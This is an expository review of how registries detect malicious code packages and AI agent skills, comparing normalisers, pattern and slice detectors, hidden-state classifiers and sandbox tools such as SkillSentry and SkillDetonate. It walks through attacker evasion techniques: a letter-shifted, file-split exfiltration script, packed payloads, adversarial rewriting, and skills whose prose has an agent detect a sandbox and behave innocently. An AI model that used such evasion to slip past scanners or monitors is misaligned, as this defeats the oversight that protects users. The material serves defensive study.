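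Some developers have commercial reasons for hiding their code. Ilia P (2023), in *Readable code for Review, but obfuscated for users*, asked on a forum for Chrome developers why Google couldn't review readable code and then obfuscate it before distribution to keep competitors from copying it. Google had already explained in its 2018 announcement that extensions run on the user's own machine, so obfuscation can't protect the code from someone determined to work out what it does. It may still deter a casual copier, but publishing disguised code would prevent outside researchers from checking what users receive.

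The boundary between obfuscation and ordinary processing is also unclear. When Google announced the ban, Wilson (2018), in *Chrome extensions cannot use obfuscation after January 1st, 2019*, asked how it applied to an extension that automatic tools had converted from another language, bundled and minified. Minification gives variables short, meaningless names, which both published taxonomies count as obfuscation. A more practical test is whether the package has to decode the code before running it. Minified code would pass, but packed code and the harmless package with the encoded string would fail. The developer of that package could fix this by publishing the bundled code as an ordinary file.

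How much harmless code the policy blocks depends on the registry. Of Yang and colleagues' 2,790 false-alarm findings, only 20 concerned obfuscated or hidden content. In 16 of these, harmless content matched a keyword or pattern, and the other four involved invisible characters with no hidden payload. This suggests that harmless skills seldom contain disguised code, so a precise rule would block few of them. An imprecise rule would block far more harmless packages on npm, where developers routinely minify and bundle their code.

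A registry that adopts the policy should record "unreadable" separately from "malicious". A developer whose package is unreadable needs to know how to fix it, and a user who has already installed it should not receive a warning about malware that nobody has found. The policy does not address harmful instructions in plain English, such as ClawHavoc's.

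## Can a scanner undo the rewriting before it judges?

A registry can try to make unreadable code readable instead of rejecting it. Normalisation converts differently written versions of the same code to one standard form, which the scanner then checks. It works against the kinds of rewriting its designers anticipated. Some detectors instead look for features that rewriting usually doesn't change, such as the order in which a program reads data and sends it elsewhere.

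### Normalising the diary script

Suppose an attacker spreads the diary script over two files. The first, settings.py, holds the file name in two pieces, with each letter moved one place along the alphabet:

```python
A1 = "ejbsz" + ".uyu"
```

The second does the copying, using a function `shift_back` that moves each letter back:

```python
a2 = shift_back(settings.A1)  # load the colour theme
shutil.copy(a2,
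    "out" + "box/" + a2)
```

All four of the rules applied earlier to the diary example would miss this version. A normaliser could undo the disguise as follows:

1. Standardise characters and layout. It deletes comments, puts each call on one line, gives variables neutral names and replaces look-alike characters from other alphabets with ordinary letters. The false comment about a colour theme disappears.
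2. Fold constants, which means working out any expression whose value never changes. This rejoins the split strings as "ejbsz.uyu" and "outbox/".
3. Bring referenced files together. The value from settings.py replaces its name, so the first line of the script now calls `shift_back("ejbsz.uyu")`.
4. Decode stored data. The function and its input are both in the package, so the normaliser can work out the result, "diary.txt".
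5. Repeat the steps until nothing changes. Both parts of the destination are now known, so another round of folding joins them.

The result is the original line, which all four rules flag:

```python
shutil.copy("diary.txt", "outbox/diary.txt")
```

For a skill, the third step could also place each script next to the instruction in SKILL.md that mentions it. Prose is harder to normalise than code because English has no equivalent of constant folding.

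### Why no normaliser handles every rewrite

An ideal normaliser N would meet two conditions for all programs P and Q:

- N(P) is equivalent to P.
- If P and Q are equivalent, N(P) and N(Q) are the same text.

A normaliser that met both conditions could be used to decide whether any two programs are equivalent, by normalising both and comparing the text. No algorithm can do that for every pair, so no normaliser that always finishes can meet both. Real normalisers meet only the first. They have a rule for each known kind of rewriting and leave other code unchanged. The steps above, for example, would not turn the loop version of the diary script into the one-line version.

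A rule that did so would break the first condition, because the two versions treat a photograph saved as diary.txt differently. A scanner can tolerate this because nobody will run the normalised program. *CASHEWS*, the paper on preparing JavaScript for LLM-based scanners, takes this approach. Its decoder aims to expose what the code does rather than recover the exact source.

### Preparing large files for a language model

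CASHEWS starts with a loop like the one above, then makes the file smaller. It separates bundled modules and hidden programs from the main code, tries to keep only the statements that could affect a sensitive operation such as a network request, and shortens very long names and strings. If it can't remove code safely, it keeps the original.

Before decoding, DeepSeek V4 Flash judged one npm package to be a probably legitimate library for Google Ads, despite its heavy obfuscation. After decoding, the model reported that a licence-checking function in the package sent system information and licence credentials to an outside address.

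The main test used 512 files of more than 25,000 tokens each, 166 of them malicious. Without preprocessing, about 30% of the files were too large for most of the scanners, and the researchers counted each unread file as having passed the scan. The table gives results for a simple scanner that makes one request to a model. If a file was still too large after preprocessing, the scanner judged its three most suspicious parts separately.

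| Model | Malicious missed, before | Malicious missed, after | FPR before | FPR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 36.7% | 21.1% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 34.9% | 19.3% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.3% | 15.7% | 0% | 0.9% |

Much of this gain came from getting the files read at all, so the figures don't measure how well decoding counters disguise. Preprocessing could make detection worse on smaller files. With a three-stage scanner using GPT-5.6 Luna, the miss rate on the large files fell from 28.3% to 20.5%, but on the full set of 4,884 files it rose from 9.5% to 13.1%. These rates imply about 100 additional misses among some 2,300 smaller malicious files. The paper concludes that CASHEWS is mainly for large files. All four researchers are affiliated with Socket, which sells a package scanner and funded the work.

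### Looking for what rewriting leaves in place

A different approach began with the semantics-aware detector that Christodorescu, Jha and colleagues described in 2005. The detector's author writes a template for a harmful behaviour, with variables in place of particular registers and constants. The detector then looks for any set of instructions with the same effect as the template, so renamed registers, reordered instructions and useless code need not prevent a match. A template for the diary theft might be "read X from the diary, then write X to the outbox", whatever the program calls X.

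In the PyPI study, Guo and colleagues learned such patterns from data. Their detector, PyGuard, represents code as a sequence of actions, such as "read a file" or "open a connection". The one-line diary script and the loop would both become "read a file, write a file".

To find useful sequences, the researchers ran four existing scanners on 18,137 packages. They collected the code that the scanners had flagged, rightly or wrongly, and added known malicious code that the scanners might have missed. GPT-4.1 described each operation, and three experts merged the descriptions into 327 kinds of action. An algorithm then searched for subsequences that separated malicious code from harmless code and kept 304 patterns:

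- 86 occurred only in malicious code.
- 192 occurred only in harmless code.
- 26 occurred in both, or gave a less certain signal.

When PyGuard examines a new package, a match with one of the first two groups decides the verdict on a file, and a malicious pattern overrides a harmless one. GPT-4.1 compares the code in the remaining files with similar known cases.

On packages held out for testing, PyGuard wrongly flagged two of 2,394 harmless packages and missed 19 of 2,363 malicious ones. In all 19, the harmful code was outside the package's own Python files. The patterns seem to matter more than the size of the model. With the same patterns, the smaller GPT-4.1-mini raised 36 false alarms on the obfuscated packages, not many more than GPT-4.1's 25.

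These results probably overstate how well PyGuard handles new attacks. The 8,543 malicious packages used to build the patterns contained only 2,283 distinct pieces of malicious code, because attackers often publish the same code many times. The researchers split the packages at random, so copies of the same code probably ended up on both sides of the split. On a separate set of newer packages, which is a fairer test, PyGuard missed 49 malicious packages and wrongly flagged five harmless ones.

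PyGuard also depends on a language model to translate code into actions correctly. In a check of 500 pieces of code, experts found that 4.8% of the actions were not in the code and 92.2% of the action sequences were entirely correct.

IntelGuard, the detector in *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection*, judges slices of code. It starts at a sensitive operation, such as sending data or running a command, and works backwards to collect the statements that supply the operation's data or decide whether it runs. This leaves out dead code and unrelated functions. In the diary script, the slice would start at the copying call and extend back to the line that reconstructs the file name.

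A language model describes what the slice does. IntelGuard then searches a collection of 4,420 entries, extracted from security companies' reports, for similar malicious code and the analysts' explanations of why it was harmful. GPT-4.1-mini uses these to judge whether the slice is malicious, and IntelGuard classifies the package as malicious if any of its slices is.

| PyPI test set | Recall | FPR |
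|---|---|---|
| Ordinary packages | 98.5% | 0.5% |
| Obfuscated packages | 97.3% | about 4.3% |

The 4.3% false-alarm rate follows from the paper's precision and recall, and amounts to about 44 of the 1,019 harmless packages. The paper credits the analysts' explanations with cutting the number of missed obfuscated packages from 880 to 28. But GPT-4o-mini alone produced the 880 misses, and IntelGuard uses GPT-4.1-mini, so part of the improvement may come from the newer model.

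The PyGuard and IntelGuard papers share a first author and used the same obfuscator, so they aren't independent evidence. That obfuscator doesn't change the order of a program's important operations. Both detectors rely on those operations, so the test favours them.

### Training on rewritten packages

A detector that learns from examples can also learn from rewritten ones, a method called adversarial training. Montaruli and colleagues used it on a classifier that combines many decision trees. The classifier's inputs are statistics about a package, such as how often the package calls sensitive functions or decodes stored text.

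The classifier caught 95.27% of malicious packages at a false positive rate of 1%, but 24.30% after the researchers' search program had rewritten the packages. The researchers then used adversarial training, adding rewritten packages to the training data, and had the search program attack the new classifier. The new classifier caught 86.81% of the rewritten packages and 95.64% of the originals.

The second attack used the six transformations from the training data in new combinations. The experiment therefore shows that the classifier learned to handle those transformations, but not that it would handle other kinds of rewriting.

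The gain was much smaller on real packages. Over 80 days, the researchers collected 122,398 releases from PyPI, 354 of them malicious. They tried adding different shares of the rewritten packages to the training data:

| Share of rewritten packages added | Malicious releases found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 242 | 1,210 |
| 20% | 246 | 1,210 |
| 50% | 237 | 1,218 |
| 100% | 146 | 1,219 |

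With the 20% share, the classifier found six more obfuscated packages and two fewer ordinary ones, a net gain of four. That gain looks like luck, because the researchers chose this share for doing best on these same releases, and with each of the other nine shares they tried, the classifier found fewer malicious releases than it did without adversarial training.

A later collection, covering 37 days and 216 malicious releases, gives better evidence because it played no part in that choice. Adversarial training raised the number of malicious releases found from 147 to 153. When the training data also included the earlier PyPI releases, adversarial training raised the number from 167 to 180, with about the same number of false alarms. Training on recent real packages helped more than training on rewritten ones, adding 20 detections without adversarial training and 27 with it.

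### Reading a model's internal state

Another approach judges a skill from a language model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for every token in the prompt. *LatentTriad* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains small classifiers on the hidden states for the skill's stated purpose, for its instructions and code, and for the end of the prompt, where the model has processed everything. The detector doesn't run the skill's code or have the model generate any text.

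On 5,830 skills from five sources, LatentTriad caught more than 99% of the malicious skills with each of seven models and wrongly flagged 1.1–1.4% of the harmless ones. But nearly 90% of the harmless skills came from one source. With each source weighted equally, LatentTriad wrongly flagged 8.0–11.2% of harmless skills. When the researchers left one source out of training and tested on it, average F1 fell from about 94% to 73.2%.

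The researchers did test LatentTriad under rewriting, with mixed results:

- In a preliminary experiment, simple classifiers learned to recognise unauthorised operations from examples in some forms, such as prose and Python, and then judged a form they had not seen, such as JSON. Using the state at the end of the prompt, they ranked a harmful example above a harmless one 90–100% of the time. This supports the idea that the states represent more than surface form, but it didn't test the finished detector.
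- An attacker program had seven rounds to rewrite attacks using the detector's feedback. It produced one new evasion against Llama and none against Qwen. The valid rewrites covered only nine blocked attacks on Llama and eight on Qwen, so the test was very small.
- In a third test, the attacker knew the detector's internals and split payloads across files. Only 11.0% of attacks succeeded against Llama, but the FPR rose from 32.3–40.8% to 49.3–80.4%.

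The last result, like skillspector's on the VulMask-style set, came with too many false alarms to show that the detector recognised the attacks. In another experiment, the researchers shuffled the symbols that linked the parts of artificial tasks, and the detector did little better than guessing. They conclude that their results do not show that the detector can reason about structure in general.

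### What cleaning up costs

CASHEWS took a median of 30 seconds on the large files and about three minutes on those above 250,000 tokens. Its researchers estimate a net saving of 34.6% after accounting for this processing, because the prompts are shorter. But scanning files that used to be skipped adds to the cost, which rose from $6.26 to $12.07 for the 512 files when GPT-5.6 Luna was used with the simple scanner.

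IntelGuard's reported cost per package is $0.0016 in a live deployment and $0.018 in a comparison with other tools, and the paper does not explain the elevenfold difference. Montaruli and colleagues' classifier takes a fraction of a second per package and needs no language model. A compact version of LatentTriad takes under 0.3 seconds, but it requires access to the model's hidden states, which commercial services do not normally provide.

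An attacker can also write code that takes a lot of time or memory to normalise. CASHEWS limits how much of each a step may use and leaves the code unchanged if the step reaches its limit. This protects the registry's machines, but the scanner then gets the disguised version.

Cleaning up code can also destroy evidence. In the full set of CASHEWS files, half of them malicious, code that builds and runs other code blocked one of the clean-up steps in 205 malicious files and only 28 harmless ones. Disguise is therefore useful evidence. If a normaliser turns an encoded file name into "diary.txt" and leaves no trace of the encoding, the scanner can't use as evidence the fact that a diary program hid the name of its own file. This may explain some of the extra misses on smaller files, but the paper doesn't test that. A normaliser could pass on a list of the disguises it removed along with the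 cleaned code. The scanner would have to treat that list as one clue among several, or it would again flag harmless packages for being obfuscated.

Some information was never in the package. CASHEWS can decrypt text if the file contains everything needed to unlock it, and it runs small pieces of a program's set-up code in isolation to recover hidden strings. Neither technique would have revealed the flatmap-stream payload, whose key was in the package it targeted. If the diary script fetched the file name from a server, the best a normaliser could produce would be

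```python
shutil.copy(v1, "outbox/" + v1)
```

where `v1` is whatever the server sends. A scanner could flag the call because its input is unknown, but harmless programs also copy files whose names they learn only when they run.

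## Does running a package catch what reading it misses?

Running a package can supply evidence that its text lacks. If the diary script gets its file name from a server, no normaliser can fill in the name, but anyone who runs the script can see which file it copies. The test helps only if the harmful step happens while the package is running. The tester must also show that the package caused the step and that the advertised task did not require it.

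### What an attack still has to do

Ji and colleagues built their detector, SkillDetonate, around the effects an attack needs. A skill that steals a password must read it and send it somewhere. A skill that installs malware must create or start a program, and a destructive one must change files outside its proper scope. All these actions go through the operating system, which handles every program's requests to open files, start processes and use the network. An attacker can split the diary script in two, shift the letters of the file name or pack the whole script, but the operating system still receives a request to open diary.txt.

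Antivirus companies used much the same idea when they ran polymorphic viruses in emulators. Skills are harder to test because part of the program is prose, which has an effect only if an agent follows it. Data can also pass through the agent, which might read a secret in one step and type it into a web request several steps later. A monitor that tracks only files and processes would not link the two steps.

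### Comparing runs with and without the skill

SkillSentry, the detector from Li and colleagues, treats a scan as a controlled experiment. Suppose a skill claims to correct the spelling in essay.txt, but its script also looks for diary.txt and copies it to the outbox. SkillSentry would test it as follows:

1. It writes a contract listing the files, operations, destinations and output that the advertised task needs. Here, the skill may read essay.txt and return corrections. Requesting more permissions does not widen the contract.
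2. It reads the package and turns each passage that might exceed the contract into a test plan. The plan states what could trigger the behaviour and what would prove that it had happened. A language model acting as a critic discards any plan that the package's text does not support.
3. It builds two test environments. One contains only what the task needs. The other also contains a decoy, here a fake diary.txt that SkillSentry monitors. If a run reveals that the behaviour needs something else, the next test can add it.
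4. It runs the same task four times, with and without the skill in each environment.
5. It removes the effects that also occur without the skill, then checks whether the remaining ones finished and whether the task needed them.

The four runs would produce these results:

| | Without the skill | With the skill |
|---|---|---|
| essay.txt only | Corrections | Corrections |
| essay.txt and the decoy diary | Corrections | Corrections, and the diary in the outbox |

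Comparing the columns shows that the skill caused the copying, and comparing the rows shows that the copying required a diary to be present. SkillSentry reports a skill as unsafe only if an effect finished, came from the skill, matches something in the package and falls outside the contract, so opening the decoy is not enough. It reports "no verified violation" only if every required test finished without such an effect. If a test could not reach the suspected behaviour, the result is "unresolved".

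According to its documentation, Oura Briefing asks before deleting temporary files, but its code has no such check. SkillSentry created fake temporary files and ran the task without giving permission to delete them. The files disappeared when the skill was on and survived when it was off, and a second test gave the same result. Another skill, Mission Control, was presented as a read-only dashboard but contained an optional setup script that let every user of the machine change a shared folder. SkillSentry created such a folder and ran the script.

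A third case, EmotionWise, is less clear. It sends text to an online service for analysis, which SkillSentry allowed, but it also read local files and credentials and ran two commands. Li and colleagues do not say whose credentials these were, and a client for an online service normally has to read its own key.

### How SkillSentry performed

On skills that nobody had rewritten to evade scanners, SkillSentry caught 94.7% to 99.5% of the harmful ones, depending on the benchmark. It wrongly flagged 4.15% of harmless skills in SkillTrustBench and 2.33% in MalSkillBench. The third benchmark, HarmfulSkillBench, has no harmless skills. The rewritten sets gave these results:

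| Rewritten set | Recall | FPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POISE (inserted instruction) | 98.35% | 6.72% | 97.55% |
| Structural | 100% | 18% | 91.74% |
| Packed | 100% | 8% | 96.15% |
| VulMask-style (payload resembling a flaw) | 76% | 0% | 86.36% |
| Average | 93.59% | 8.18% | 92.95% |

SkillSentry's recall exceeded its false-positive rate by at least 76 points on every set, so it did not get these results by flagging everything. But it flagged 18% of harmless skills in the structural set, nearly as many as Cisco's scanner with a language model (19.57%). Running a skill shows what it did, but a language model still has to decide whether the task required it. Li and colleagues found that this stage depended most on the choice of model. With other models, F1 on SkillTrustBench fell as low as 81.82%. Scores averaged 73.89% when one model designed the tests and a different one judged them, against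 93.57% when one model did both.

The researchers also removed parts of SkillSentry to find out what each contributed. Each cell for the two mixed benchmarks gives recall, then FPR.

| Version | HarmfulSkillBench recall | SkillTrustBench | MalSkillBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SkillSentry | 99.5% | 96.1 / 4.2 | 94.7 / 2.3 |
| Reading the package, no running | 78% | 80 / 12 | 84 / 4 |
| Running, no guidance from the package's text | 2% | 8 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
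| No critic | 52% | 48 / 4 | 64 / 8 |
| No decoys | 78% | 80 / 4 | 84 / 16 |
| No comparison run without the skill | 76% | 76 / 8 | 84 / 12 |

Running skills on ordinary tasks, with no guidance from their text, caught only 2% to 8% of the harmful ones. It raised no false alarms, but it almost never created the conditions that the attacks needed. SkillSentry therefore needs to read the package to know what to test. Without decoys, it had the same recall as reading alone on all three benchmarks, which suggests that running the skills improved detection mainly because the decoys gave the attacks something to act on.

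These differences are imprecise. The percentages for the reduced versions are consistent with samples of about 25 harmful and 25 harmless skills from each mixed benchmark, and 50 skills from HarmfulSkillBench, while those for the full system come from the complete benchmarks. The reduced versions were therefore tested on a different set of skills, and in a sample of 25, one skill can move a score by four points. Li and colleagues also report that removing the final check on completed effects raised the average FPR to 34%, but the MalSkillBench part of that average is consistent with one false alarm among only two harmless skills. Recall without guidance is too low to be explained by sampling chance, but the smaller differences could be.

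It is also unclear how many skills ended up unresolved, and whether the scores count them as passed. A registry would need to know this, because every unresolved skill requires a human reviewer or another test.

### Following a marked secret

SkillDetonate runs a skill once, without a comparison run, and traces where sensitive data goes. Suppose that diary.txt is on its list of sensitive files and the outbox stands for an outside server:

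1. A script from the skill tries to open diary.txt. SkillDetonate intercepts the request and returns a marker, such as "#data1", instead of the diary's text.
2. The script encodes what it received and saves it in a temporary file. SkillDetonate treats every file that a process writes after reading marked data as marked too, so encoding or encrypting the data doesn't hide where it came from.
3. A second program reads the temporary file and tries to copy the contents to the outbox.
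4. The outbox is not on the list of trusted destinations, so SkillDetonate reports a violation.

The marker also solves the problem of data passing through the agent. If the agent opens the diary itself, it sees only "#data1", so if it later includes that marker in a message, the data must have come from the diary.

A separate rule covers changes to the machine. Once the agent has read a skill, any files it writes on the skill's behalf must go into approved folders, and programs from untrusted sources must not be installed or run. If a packed skill unpacks a new instruction file into its own folder during the scan, SkillDetonate also gives that file to the same agent, as if it had come with the package.

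Ji and colleagues tested SkillDetonate on synthetic attacks in three forms, then removed its two main mechanisms one at a time:

| Version | Recall, original | Recall, structural | Recall, packed | Average FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SkillDetonate | 98.0% | 96.7% | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| No tracing of marked data | 99.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 16.0% |
| No following of new instructions | 98.0% | 96.0% | 30.0% | 0.7% |

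The full version of SkillDetonate had an average recall of 96.7%. Without tracing, it caught almost as many attacks but raised eight times as many false alarms, because it could not tell whether a skill that used both a sensitive file and the network had sent the file out. When it did not follow new instructions, it missed most packed attacks. The full version also caught 89.3% of attacks that an independent method had disguised as programming flaws. Including these lowers its average recall over four forms to 94.8%.

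The 2% false positive rate comes from three false alarms in 150 tests, which covered 50 harmless skills in three forms each. The rate in a real registry would depend on how someone writes the lists of sensitive files and trusted destinations. For example, a skill that reads its own access key from a protected file and sends it to the company that issued it could break the rule unless the company's server is on the trusted list. For dual-use operations like this, tracing shows where the key went, but the list determines whether that was allowed.

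### Results on real malicious skills

On the 622 real malicious skills, SkillDetonate caught 87.6% of the originals, 83.8% after structural rewriting and 90.5% after packing, an average of 87.3%. Rewriting barely affected its recall, while that of Cisco's scanner fell sharply. The naive agent is a more useful comparison because it used the same agent software and language model but only read the skill. SkillDetonate beat it by 3.5 percentage points on the originals, 4.4 after structural rewriting and 33.9 after packing. In this test, running a skill helped mainly when the model could not read the payload.

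This part of the test included no harmless skills, so it gives no false-positive rate for either method. It also leaves out the 81 of 703 skills whose effects the sandbox could not reproduce, so it overstates how many of the collected attacks the sandbox could catch. Ji and colleagues call the resulting figure a lower bound on recall because the obstacles were practical, but a registry using the same sandbox would face them too. If SkillDetonate had missed all 81, it would have caught about 545 of the 703 originals, or 78%.

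The collection also contains many duplicates, and 193 skills remained after Yang and colleagues removed them. The 87% therefore depends heavily on how SkillDetonate handled a few attacks that were copied many times.

### Combining rules, a sandbox and a language model

In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le and colleagues combine evidence from reading and running each skill before reaching a verdict. Their pipeline searches the skill with 58,674 rules, then has Claude Opus 4.8 try it in a sandbox for up to five minutes. The model performs only safe steps, such as setup checks and trial runs on dummy data. It skips dangerous steps, recording what the skill instructed it to do and why it refused. The sandbox also records system requests, network traffic and changes to files.

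A fixed formula then scores the evidence from the sandbox. Each suspicious pattern starts with 40, 70 or 100 points according to its severity. The pipeline multiplies this by a factor from 0.45, for a vague remark with no source in the skill, to 1.15, for an action that several records confirm, and applies some upper and lower limits. If e₁ is the highest adjusted score and the others are e₂, e₃ and so on, the total is

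S = min(100, e₁ + 0.1 × (e₂ + e₃ + …) + B),

where B is a bonus of up to 15 points for independent evidence. Two patterns scoring 70 and 28, with no bonus, give 70 + 2.8 = 72.8. A score of 35 counts as malicious. The researchers did not test how much their results depend on these numbers.

Finally, a group of language models weighs the skill's files, the rule matches and the sandbox evidence. The researchers tested this stage on 140 skills that they had kept out of development, giving it different evidence each time:

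| Evidence available to the models | Malicious caught (of 80) | Harmless flagged (of 60) | Recall minus FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill's files only | 54 | 21 | 32.5 points |
| Files and rule matches | 28 | 3 | 30.0 points |
| Files and sandbox evidence | 63 | 5 | 70.4 points |
| All three | 68 | 5 | 76.7 points |

Sandbox evidence more than doubled the gap between recall and the false positive rate. Adding rule matches to the sandbox evidence caught five more malicious skills with no new false alarms, but rule matches without the sandbox evidence made the models miss most attacks. The full pipeline's F1 score was 0.89.

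Running the skills may not account for all of this gain. The sandbox agent, Claude Opus 4.8, had to read each skill to decide which steps were too dangerous to run, and its notes became part of the evidence. It is also a different and probably stronger model than Qwen3.5 122B, which gave the final verdict. The pipeline discounts the agent's remarks unless it can trace them to the skill's files, but a traced remark about a skipped step still comes from reading. A fairer comparison would have Opus 4.8 read each skill without running it and give its opinion to the final model.

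With more evidence, dual-use operations still caused false alarms. One of the five false alarms was for research-lookup, a skill that installs a vendor's software and uses an access key. Its sandbox score was 27.5, below the threshold, and one finding described the installation command as harmless, but the final verdict was malicious, with a score of 92.

The researchers ran each skill once and did not test skills rewritten to evade the pipeline. Their results are therefore evidence that sandbox records help detect ordinary malicious skills, but not that the pipeline withstands rewriting.

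### When the harmful step never happens

A run may show nothing harmful only because the test didn't reach the harmful part. The agent may have ignored the harmful instruction, as happened in most of SkillDetonate's misses on real skills. A cautious agent is safer for its user but less useful for testing, because when it refuses an instruction there is no effect to observe. Ji and colleagues suggest training a special agent that follows every instruction inside the sandbox.

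*Runtime Skill Audit* (Lan and Xiao, 2026) describes a tool that runs each skill on tasks designed to exercise its risky parts. If the agent refuses a harmful instruction, the tool still classifies the skill as malicious and records that the agent blocked the harm. This would catch some of the attacks that SkillDetonate misses, but the verdict depends on the agent's judgement of what is harmful. SkillSentry instead requires a completed effect, so it should flag fewer harmless skills, but it can't flag a skill whose instructions the agent always refuses.

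Other attacks failed in the sandbox because a server or an account was missing. Lan and Xiao's tool supplies stand-ins for missing applications, such as a fake Gmail command, and records how the skill tries to use them. If a bad setup makes a run fail, a language model tries to repair the setup. When Guo and colleagues checked the skills for their benchmark, some runs failed because the agent never used the skill or because a syntax error stopped the script.

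Running a package may also miss harmful behaviour because its trigger never occurs, as with the diary script that acts only on Fridays. Other skills might wait for a particular file or for several sessions. SkillSentry can create a trigger condition that it finds by reading the package, but it may miss one that it can't find in the text. Packing alone didn't cause this problem in SkillSentry's own test, where it caught every packed attack. Malware can also act harmlessly when it detects a test environment, and a skill can do this through prose instructions that have the agent judge whether it is in a sandbox. Ji and colleagues recommend more realistic environments and repeated runs with different requests. These reduce the problem, but no test can guarantee that it has triggered every hidden behaviour.

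Repetition helps with some of these failures but not others. If each run has a probability p of reaching the harmful step, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of n runs reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each run has an independent 50% chance of reaching the malicious step, three runs will reach it at least once 87.5% of the time. If the attack needs a file that the sandbox doesn't contain, the chance is zero and more runs don't help.

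Skills can do much more than they do in a single run. In *Beyond Maliciousness*, Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran all but three of 6,309 skills from ClawHub and SkillsMP, most of them once. Half contained evidence that they could run system commands, but only about one in twelve did so during the run. Some skills included a setup script that changed the agent's lasting configuration, but the agent never ran it because no other file mentioned it. A reader could easily find such a script.

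Reading and running also flagged mostly different skills as threats, with 303 flagged by reading, 44 by running, and only 11 by both. The 292 skills flagged only by reading may not all be attacks, because the researchers had not finished checking which flags were correct. About a third of the skills with any sign of a threat were openly published hacking tools, which look dangerous in text but may do nothing covert when run. The sandbox's flags are also weak evidence, because they covered only three kinds of threat, two of which were already known to cause false alarms.

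The same study supports SkillSentry's use of comparison runs. For a smaller group of skills, Pandey and colleagues also ran the agent without the skill. In every control session, the agent ran system commands and read environment variables, where programs often keep settings and keys. A detector that attributed everything in the recording to the skill would have flagged all of these sessions.

### What running costs

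On a sample of 200 skills from SkillTrustBench, SkillSentry took an average of 119 seconds per skill. Cisco's default rules took under four seconds, and Cisco's scanner with a language model took 51. On the other two benchmarks, SkillSentry took 52 and 78 seconds. SkillDetonate took 153 seconds per skill, compared with 21 for Cisco's scanner in the same study.

The difference in model use is larger. SkillSentry used about 188,000 input tokens per skill on SkillTrustBench, roughly 20 times as many as Cisco's scanner with a language model, because it designs tests, runs the agent repeatedly and has a model examine the records. SkillDetonate used about 14,000 tokens because it runs one session and applies fixed rules to the result.

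These times are manageable for a registry. Scanning the 85,130 skills that Yang and colleagues collected from ClawHub would take about 120 to 150 days on one machine, or a day or two on 100 machines. New skills and new versions would need scanning as they arrived. The roughly 16 billion tokens SkillSentry would use on the whole collection would be harder to afford. Running three tests instead of one would roughly triple both the time and the tokens. Using cheaper scanners as a first filter would save only the time and tokens needed to run the skills they had already blocked.

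The running time of the pipeline in *The Devil Wears Markdown* is less certain. The final reasoning stage took a median of 109 seconds, but Truong-Le and colleagues did not record separate times for the rules and the sandbox.

### Who has tested these tools?

The published results for SkillSentry, SkillDetonate, Runtime Skill Audit and the combined pipeline all appear to come from the teams that built them. The broad comparison by Yang and colleagues covers six detectors that don't run the skill, and mentions three of these runtime tools only as related work. Another team, Pandey and colleagues, provides evidence about running skills in general, but it used a scanner built and operated by Metano Labs, which employs three of the five researchers.

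Lan and Xiao got similar results with Runtime Skill Audit, which caught 44 of 50 malicious skills and wrongly flagged four of 50 harmless ones. They then had an attacker program rewrite 20 malicious skills over several rounds. Their tool caught 19 or 20 in every round, while most of the static detectors failed after one or two rounds.

The attacker program in that test created four versions of each skill per round and kept the one that best evaded the static detectors, so it did not select for versions that would behave well in the sandbox. Ji and colleagues likewise tuned their structural rewriting against Cisco's scanner, not SkillDetonate. These experiments are good evidence that changing how an attack looks does little to hide it from a runtime detector. They don't show how well the detectors would do against an attacker who could submit a skill, see the runtime verdict and try again.

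## What should a test against rewriting measure?

A test against rewriting has to separate the effect of the code's new form on the scanner's score from other causes of a changed score, such as a payload that no longer works, a wrong label or chance. Most published tests control for only some of these, so their main results can be misleading even when they are calculated correctly.

### Comparing verdicts before and after

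The basic test scores each package, rewrites it, scores it again and compares the two verdicts. Software testers call this metamorphic testing. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents it as a response to the "oracle problem", the difficulty of testing a program when nobody knows the correct output. The tester checks a relation that must hold between the outputs for related inputs. For example, a program that labels the mood of a sentence should give "The movie is good" and "The movie is excellent" the same label. If the labels differ, the program has a fault, even if nobody has decided what the label should be.

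For a scanner S, a package P and a rewriting r that preserves P's effects, the relation is

S(r(P)) = S(P).

A scanner that flags the one-line diary script but passes the loop version breaks this relation. A tester could therefore take thousands of unlabelled packages from a registry, rewrite them and count the changed verdicts. A good scanner must satisfy the relation, but a scanner that flags everything or passes everything satisfies it too, so the test also needs packages that the tester knows to be harmful or harmless.

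Comparing verdicts package by package also reveals more than comparing two recall figures. Suppose a scanner gives these verdicts on 100 harmful packages:

| | Flagged after rewriting | Passed after rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 62 | 18 |
| Passed before | 8 | 12 |

Recall falls from 80% to 70% after rewriting because the scanner misses 18 packages it had caught before and catches eight it had missed. If the two kinds of change were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in 13, so the fall is only weak evidence that rewriting helps the attacker.

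In part of their study, Ji and colleagues measure the bypass rate, which is the share of packages flagged by a scanner before rewriting that it passed afterwards. The rate was 18 of 80, or 22.5%. It measures the effect of rewriting but ignores packages that the scanner missed from the start. They took the skills for this part from published lists of known malicious publishers, names and files. This sample suits a bypass rate, which needs packages that scanners already catch, but it would inflate an estimate of recall.

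The verdicts of LLM-based scanners vary between runs, so the tester should scan the original several times and use the rate of changed verdicts as a baseline. For the same reason, Honarvar and colleagues ran every version five times with each model when they tested AI agents on rewritten security puzzles. They used 16 puzzles, 24 versions of each and 13 model configurations, for a total of 24,960 runs.

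### Broken payloads and missing verdicts

A rewritten package that the scanner passes counts as a miss only if it still does harm, which the tester has to confirm by running it. The tester should also report how many packages the rewriting broke. Suppose one kind of rewriting breaks 40 of 100 packages, and the scanner passes 30 of the 60 that still work. Another kind breaks none of the 100, and the scanner passes 35. Recall on working packages is 50% for the first kind and 65% for the second, yet the second gets more working attacks past the scanner.

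Scans that end without a verdict need similar care. If a scanner flags T of N harmful packages and gives no verdict on U of them, its recall in practice lies between

T / N, if the registry publishes packages without a verdict, and (T + U) / N, if it blocks them.

Yang and colleagues left failed scans out of their rates. The rule-based scanner skillscan-security failed to scan 53 of the 886 malicious skills and flagged 709 of the other 833, which gives the published recall of 85.1%. If the registry had published those 53 skills, they would count as misses and recall would have been 80.0%.

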